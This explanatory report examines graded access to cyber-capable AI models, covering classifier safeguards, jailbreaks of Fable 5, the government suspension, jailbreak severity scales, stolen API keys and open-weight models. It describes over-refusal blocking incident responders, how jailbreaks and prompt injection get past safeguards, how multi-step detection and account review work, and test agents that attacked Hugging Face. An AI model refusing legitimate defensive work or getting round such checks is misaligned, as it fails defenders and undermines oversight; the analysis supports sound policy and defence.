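The main argument for graded access is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic argued in April that models as capable as Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people who would not deploy them safely, so defenders should find and repair flaws first. Flynn calls this period an "adaptation window". It is long enough for a particular flaw if

time to find it + time to write a patch + time to install the patch < head start.

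Google has given defenders only short periods of early access. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that vetted defenders received the model without guardrails around the start of October. Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that selected defenders had access to Argon's successor, Carbon, from 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 10 November, 13 days later.

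If the maker of the login product had found a flaw on the first of those 13 days and released a patch on the tenth, Marlock would have had three days to install it. In the original attack, Marlock had left a patch uninstalled for three weeks.

Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview in April, and AISI reported an open-weight model roughly equal to Mythos 5 in December. This gave the partners a head start of up to eight months over attackers who use downloaded models, which is enough time for many slow companies to install a patch. The head start would be much shorter against an attacker who stole a partner's access or got past Fable's classifiers.

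Vetted users' advantage also lasts longer than the wait for a public release, because they keep their extra permissions afterwards. An intruder with an ordinary account for a newly released model still has to deal with its safeguards.

A scheme can protect many more organisations than it admits. If Anthropic admitted the maker of the login product, every customer could benefit from the resulting patches, whereas admitting Marlock would help one haulage company. Google uses this reasoning to include widely used technology platforms among its first partners, along with governments and operators of critical infrastructure. This is a good argument for admitting software makers first, but doing so doesn't help a company whose own staff wrote the vulnerable code.

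### Defenders outside the schemes

The companies' choices also affect competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios argued that access to models was now a source of advantage in the industry, along with talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies helped decide who had it.

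The companies that decide who gets access have a financial interest in the decision. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue, but OpenAI says on its help page that a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Google, however, tells applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, and directs those who aren't customers to instructions for becoming one.

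The published criteria leave a lot to the companies' judgement. Google restricted an earlier cyber model in July without saying how it would choose users, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a large security company will show more easily than a haulage company. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence is far more specific, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large projects like Glasswing.

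Foreign defenders have a further problem, because these companies are American and the US government takes part in some decisions about access. It helps Anthropic review every application for the Specialized level, so a European grid operator that needs this level also depends on a foreign government. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic restored it to "a set of US organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most of the supporters on an early list for OpenAI's scheme were large American banks and technology companies.

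The schemes do admit foreign organizations. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access. This works reasonably well for large allied institutions but is less help to a small firm in a country whose government has no influence in Washington.

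The companies mainly serve small organisations by giving them a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves. A product that only returns a list of suggested patches is harder to misuse. Business customers can have Mythos scan their own code in this way, and Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

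OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which companies such as Accenture, Cisco and Sophos use the models on their customers' behalf. Marlock might never qualify for Daybreak Red, but it could hire a firm that does. It would have to pay that firm, though, and a standard product can help only with the tasks its designers expected.

### Hugging Face and the cost of refusal

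In July 2026, Hugging Face's incident responders tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the logs of an attack that turned out to come from OpenAI's own test agents. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and used it to work out what had happened.

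In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting software security. The attacking agents had run with reduced safeguards, while the defenders could not get help from OpenAI's models. He added that Chinese open-weight models appeared to have none of these restrictions, and that users could probably train away any that existed. He concluded that constraints meant to make people safer might be making them less safe.

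One reply is that trusted access is designed for this situation. OpenAI's second level already covered malware analysis in May, and an approved responder should have met fewer refusals. But a company that first applies during an attack may not be able to wait even two days. Hugging Face's intruder moved through its systems over a single weekend. Defenders would have to get approval in advance, and many won't think to apply until they need access.

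Hugging Face's experience was not unusual. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's new Blue level explicitly included incident response.

The case shows that refusals can delay a defender at a bad moment, but not that everyone should have unrestricted access to the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse logs, but finding a zero-day is much harder, and an attacker may gain far more from the best model than a log analyst would. Willison's argument is strongest for work that mainly helps defenders and that open-weight models already do well. Blocking such work hinders attackers very little, since they can download the open-weight models.

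### Identity, purpose and permission

A verified identity doesn't prove an honest purpose, so the schemes also keep records and limit how members may use the models. Anthropic requires companies and governments that test their own systems to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. However, applicants provide this confirmation themselves, and a dishonest applicant could lie.

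Keeping records makes it riskier to lie to get access. An intruder who passes the check leaves a verified name attached to the account, and the provider can examine stored conversations if it later learns of an attack. Storage also creates a risk for honest users, because a tester's conversations may describe a client's unfixed security flaws. Anthropic lets some organisations with existing exemptions avoid the storage requirement, and it is developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure and monitors it automatically.

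### What would count as evidence?

Graded access is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, by helping defenders repair flaws earlier and by blocking attackers, than it causes by leaving honest defenders without help and giving power to vetted users who turn out to be dishonest. Judging this requires knowing how many serious flaws defenders repaired before attackers found them, how often verified users misused their access, what refused attackers did next, and how much slower the excluded defenders were.

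The companies have published evidence for only parts of this. OpenAI's completion rates show that its levels change what a model will do, which is necessary for the scheme to work, but they don't show who benefits. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish research that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. This supports the claim that vetted defenders gain speed, although it comes from a partner's endorsement on OpenAI's own page. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but a flaw remains dangerous until users install a patch.

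Anthropic's September misuse report found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, while spies and extortionists were using its weaker ones. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but also with the most careful attackers escaping notice. The finding also doesn't account for attackers who moved to other companies' models.

A fair comparison would mean admitting some eligible organisations at random and making the others wait. Break-ins would be a poor measure because they are fairly rare. Suppose 10% of organisations normally suffered a serious break-in each year, and access halved that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 organisations in each group, or 860 in total, which is more than Google's 650 partners.

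Repair times would be more practical, since one organisation may repair hundreds of flaws in a year. Researchers could run a rough version of this test on Anthropic's two waves of Glasswing partners, by comparing how quickly the April and June groups repaired serious flaws between those months, when only the April group had the model. They would also need each group's repair times from before April, because the first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which probably repaired their software faster even without the model.

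## How well do safeguards on a deployed model work?

Claude Fable 5, which is available to the public, differs from Claude Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse of a deployed model. Anthropic does not expect any single safeguard to stop a determined attacker, so it uses several in a row, an approach called defence in depth. Someone who gets past one still faces the others.

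If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten and fail independently, only one in a thousand will get past all three. In practice their failures overlap, because a harmful request that the model fails to recognize will often get past a classifier too. Combining safeguards therefore helps most when they use different evidence, such as the text of a request and the history of the account that sent it.

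### From refusal to ban

Anthropic's first safeguard is training the model to decline dangerous requests. This training makes the model likely to refuse, but a convincing enough false story can overcome that tendency. The spies in GTG-1002 did this by misleading Claude about who they were.

Classifiers then check the conversation as it happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two stages. A probe, a small detector that works on the model's internal numbers rather than its text, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the second model on harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because it thinks such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

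Anthropic tested the safeguards on 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. Nobody was disguising the work, so the result shows how well the classifiers recognise exploit-writing done openly. It also shows that an agent can get some way into a task before anything stops it.

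It is easier to get one question past a classifier than a whole attack, as mtslive points out in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*. If a trick gets each step past the classifiers 90% of the time and the steps are independent, an attack of 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, would finish without an alarm only about 3% of the time. This protection disappears if one trick works reliably at every step. Researchers call a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour a universal jailbreak.

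In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, but developers who connect their own software to Fable don't get this transfer by default. Anthropic's tests of the two models, with safeguards off, give an idea of what a blocked user loses:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find an input that crashes a fully patched program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
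| Write a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The transfer to Opus 4.8 removes most of the ability to write exploits but much less of the ability to find flaws. Wrongly transferring an honest user therefore does less harm than refusing them, although Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may still refuse the request.

Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests, so Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days. Anthropic says this policy has somewhat hurt its relationship with customers. If an attacker spreads the work over several months, the early conversations might be deleted before the misuse becomes visible, unless Anthropic keeps notes for longer on accounts it already suspects.

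If the analysis finds misuse, the provider can ban the account, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. A banned attacker can go to another company, so providers also share what they learn. In a 2025 report, Anthropic listed threat intelligence and "rapid response" among its safeguards, alongside classifiers, later monitoring, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

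### The safety margin

In early July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers use for requests about computer security:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit the work to known users |
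| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart | Allow |

A classifier cannot perfectly follow the categories Anthropic intends. Harmful and harmless requests overlap, so any dividing line will misclassify some of them. Anthropic deliberately draws the line so that the classifier blocks doubtful requests and also some that are probably harmless, because some similar requests are harmful. These probably harmless requests form the safety margin.

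The margin also keeps some jailbreaks from reaching dangerous behaviour. A minor jailbreak may only unlock a request that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin and unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made Fable's margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected the false alarms to frustrate users.

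Those users include the people the margin is supposed to protect. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign. Yet in the same month, safeguards on leading commercial models stopped Hugging Face's responders from doing such work.

### A million requests

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but attackers are usually a small minority of a popular model's users.

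| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 29,997 | 969,903 | 999,900 |
| Total | 30,096 | 969,904 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses one harmful request in a hundred, which sounds excellent. But only 99 of its 30,096 flags are real, or about 0.3%. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

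share of flags that are real = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Because misuse is so rare here, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Catching every case of misuse would leave that share at 0.3%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.3% would raise it to about 3%.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would find one harmful request every 25 hours of work. The provider would need more than 300 people working eight-hour days to review every flag, and people who see 300 false alarms for each real one tend to stop looking carefully. Automatic bans would be worse, since they would hit about 300 honest requests for each harmful one. The sensible automatic response to a single flag is therefore a mild one, such as a transfer to a weaker model.

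The average false-alarm rate of 3% is misleading for defenders. If 40,000 of the harmless requests are about security, and all the false alarms are among these, the classifier blocks 75% of defenders' requests.

A second check can clear most of the false flags. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier reads only the flagged requests, keeps 98% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. About 97 real flags and 1,500 false ones would remain. Only about 6% of the flags would then be real, but reviewers would have about a twentieth as many flags to review.

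Reviewing accounts instead of individual requests can help even more. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts with 20 requests each, and five intruders sent all the harmful ones. If the provider reviews only accounts that the first classifier flagged at least five times, the review will almost certainly include all five intruders. If false alarms fell at random, it would also include only about 13 honest accounts, so more than a quarter of the reviewed accounts would belong to intruders.

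False alarms are concentrated among security testers and software maintainers, whom the classifier can flag as often as it flags intruders. Account analysis is therefore good at clearing people who trigger the classifier once, but much worse at telling security professionals from criminals.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company released it then because it had become more confident in its guardrails. The US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break them.

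Earlier results were mixed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that in January one of Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. AISI also developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had said at the launch that it could not make the model immune.

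Within days of the release, the US government learned of a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

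On Friday 12 June, ten days after an executive order on AI and security, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

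Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

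The administration said less in public. It described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", and according to CNAS it acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The case for acting quickly was reasonable. Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could not immediately know how far the jailbreak extended, and a suspension would be easier to reverse than an attack.

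Nationality was a poor basis for restricting access, though. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and most of the foreigners whom the directive excluded were honest. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted and already had permission to do work that Fable's classifiers blocked. Defenders lost their best model because of a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

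Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that several weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight other models it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached into the safety margin but exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

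This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little risk. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a bypass demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. A more direct test would apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete, but Anthropic's post gives no results from such a test.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects the model's answers to lack the detail an attacker would need. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But later analysis is designed to detect patterns such as 99 blocked attempts from one account.

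The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one can block many harmless requests. In the invented example, raising the false-alarm rate from 3% to 4% would block another 9,999 a day, when the classifier had been missing only one harmful request.

The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Anthropic reported that researchers at the government's CAISI had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the suspension is easier to explain by the lack of any agreed way to decide how serious a particular jailbreak is than by the safeguards' general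 quality.

CNAS similarly wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing them and testing them on other companies' models. Such a process might have shown within days that weaker models could produce the same results.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners while the models were still offline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to decide which software flaws to repair first. The draft scores a jailbreak on four measures:

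| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
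| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The sum gives a provisional level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. They could raise it, for example, if someone has used the jailbreak to find a new critical flaw in widely used software.

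Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports some of Anthropic's example jailbreak ratings. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless example of a database attack taken from common tutorials.

A jailbreak's CJS level can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Log4Shell was a very serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have given an attacker something nobody else had. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the bypass in Amazon's report would get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked.

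The scale therefore measures marginal risk, which is the right quantity for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it is a poor measure of total danger. If every widely available model could write a certain kind of exploit, jailbreaks that elicited it would all score zero, however much damage it did.

Adding the four scores can also put very different jailbreaks at the same starting level. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other measures has the same total as one that scores 1 on each, even if the first gives an expert a highly damaging exploit and the second slightly helps some beginners. Graders can correct this by raising the level, but the result then depends on their judgement.

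CNAS proposed its own set of four measures a few days before Anthropic published its details. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth deserves a separate score because a jailbreak that works for one answer is far less useful to an intruder than one that lasts for 32 steps.

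### Who does the grading?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*) welcome the grading scale but object that developers still grade jailbreaks of their own models. A company that advertises how well its safeguards resist attack has a reason to give a successful jailbreak a low score. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and reports that these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own deadlines for fixes.

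Many researchers have trouble reporting a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports about biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign agreements that can require them to keep their findings secret indefinitely. A researcher who refuses to sign may have no safe way to tell the developer, and publishing the technique would make it available to attackers.

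After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure rather than to the size of the risk, because Anthropic kept its stricter rules for biological and chemical weapons.

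One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected developer and publish how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988, passing reports of flaws to the companies that must repair them. A clearinghouse would also make developers easier to compare. Research by Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques.

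### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports safety testing on the severity scale and says that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This does not rule out a less severe jailbreak, such as a CJS-3. The classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so the test can no longer measure improvement.

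Fable 5.1 kept a wide safety margin but gave fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at its launch. Just moving the line between allowed and blocked requests would have reduced false alarms only by missing more attacks. Anthropic updated the classifiers and also changed the policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs. Companies usually sell software in compiled form, so attackers often have only that, while defenders usually have the source code.

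This distinction works less well for open-source software. The code for Marlock's login product is public, so the maintainer and the intruder can both ask Fable 5.1 to list the code's flaws. The classifiers should still stop the intruder from getting a finished exploit, but the intruder could take the list to a model with weaker safeguards.

In Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 cooperated with misuse and accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Because the model's own refusals are slightly less dependable, more of the protection depends on the classifiers around it, which work only on traffic that passes through Anthropic's safeguards.

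## What happens when access controls are missing or bypassed?

Attackers can get around a provider's access rules and classifiers by using a stolen account or by running an open-weight model on their own machines. If they use a stolen account, the provider still runs the model and can read the requests, but it is wrong about who is sending them. It can close the account within minutes of discovering the theft. An open-weight model running on an attacker's machine sends the provider no requests to read, and nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

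### Stolen and resold accounts

Software that uses an AI model usually identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret code much like a password. Suppose the developer of Marlock Haulage's mail-sorting assistant left its key in a public file. Anyone who finds the key can send requests as Marlock, and Marlock pays for them.

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and avoid detection because the provider's records attribute the activity to the owner. This cover undermines access rules because the provider checked the identity of the owner, not the thief. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts have more than doubled this year. Some password-stealing programs now look for the files where coding assistants keep their keys.

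In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic calls this person GTG-50029. The targets were European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist collected keys that developers had accidentally published and used many of them, so that the requests mixed with the owners' ordinary traffic.

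Working alone with Anthropic's weaker models, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some showing people's political opinions, along with party donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some of them from minors. The hacktivist also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back, and built a dark-web service where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

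GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to attack hotel-booking and financial-technology companies. In one case it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The group then turned to the AI industry. It used prompt injection to extract keys from an AI vendor's automated test environment. The keys gave it access to several providers' models, and it used them to run further attacks. It used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days.

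The group said it wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. This is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic is reporting on its own defences and could not report a successful attempt it had missed. Other groups have also tried to get restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A vetted penetration tester's key would be far more useful to them than Marlock's.

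### Who could have noticed?

Marlock knows best what its assistant normally does. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 requests a day. If a thief uses its stolen key to send another 9,000, the bill rises tenfold, and even an overworked IT manager would probably notice. If the thief instead spreads the 9,000 requests across 90 stolen keys, each owner with similar usage sees a rise of only 10%. The model's developer has a better chance of catching this thief because it can read the requests and spot ones that don't fit the assistant's job, such as a haulier's mail assistant probing a political party's website.

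| Party | What it could notice | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A higher bill, or use at odd hours | Small increases look normal |
| Reseller | A buyer whose requests don't match the stated business | A dishonest reseller profits from the theft |
| Cloud host | New AI services and sudden demand for computing power | The owner may have ordered them |
| Developer | The content of requests, and similar work under several keys | It can't see requests to other developers |

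Mitchell describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account, switched on AI services, rented computers and asked for a higher limit on graphics processors. The cloud host could easily have asked the account's owner to confirm the request through another channel. An AI developer sees less of an attack than it might seem, because attackers use models from several companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an espionage group with links to China used a tool to switch between the models it queried, which included Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex.

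Resellers of AI access sometimes steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. It also used its software to steal their Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

Customers can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing their keys often. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks and compromised a French retail chain during that time. Under the seven-day limit in Anthropic's access scheme, that key would have stopped working after a week at most. But replacing a key doesn't help if the thief's program is still on the owner's computer. Anthropic found one such program that kept collecting new logins after the owner had reset the old ones.

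### Models without a provider

The only provider safeguards that come with a downloaded model are its trained refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can often reverse these refusals easily.

Attackers may not need to bypass safeguards, because some models have refused no attack tasks in tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China), refused none of the attack tasks that the security company Irregular gave it. Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor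 of Zhipu AI, but Irregular's result also suggests that the model's safeguards are weak.

The safeguards outside the model remain. An exploit written on a private machine still has to work against Marlock's server, where a patch, an alarm or a second login check could stop it. The criminals also need somewhere to run the model and a way to make money from the break-in, and the police can still arrest them.

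### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their releases.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
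| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August) | Closed models in general | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber abilities matched those of Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes an index in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from several tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an earlier estimate by Lyptus Research, which put open-weight models' lag at 5.7 months. For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

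These estimates agree fairly well, but a single test can produce a very different estimate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 was only two months older. But CyberGym no longer distinguishes well between strong models, as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 showed.

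The match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 is also approximate. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, either model could be much better than the other. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to complete. Each successful attack cost about $42.

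Some tests may measure memory as well as skill. Irregular added flaws to open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, so it may distort the absolute scores more than the lag between open-weight and closed models. However, AISI may have underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the most out of them, as an attacker would.

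Despite the lag, one of the latest open-weight models has built working attacks on real software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including a realistic offline environment, so a beginner could not have started with $1,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about as much spending.

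Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise and triggered no safeguards when they used GLM-5.3 through providers, including Z.ai itself. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers, but this result shows that its monitoring may not be good enough to stop an attack.

### What attackers use

There is much less evidence about attackers' use of local models than about the models' abilities. Google found that the fully automated attackers it studied combined commercial and locally hosted models. GTG-50020 used what Anthropic calls a local model gateway, but this doesn't prove that the group ran a model itself, because a gateway can pass requests to a remote provider.

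Public attack frameworks, which are ready-made scaffolds that let a model carry out the stages of an attack, are easier to trace. Security testers also use them. Miessler counts 154, of which 14 have appeared in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven have links to confirmed breaches. Most of the 154 may therefore matter little for crime, although the 14 include only frameworks that investigators recognised. Both GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public frameworks.

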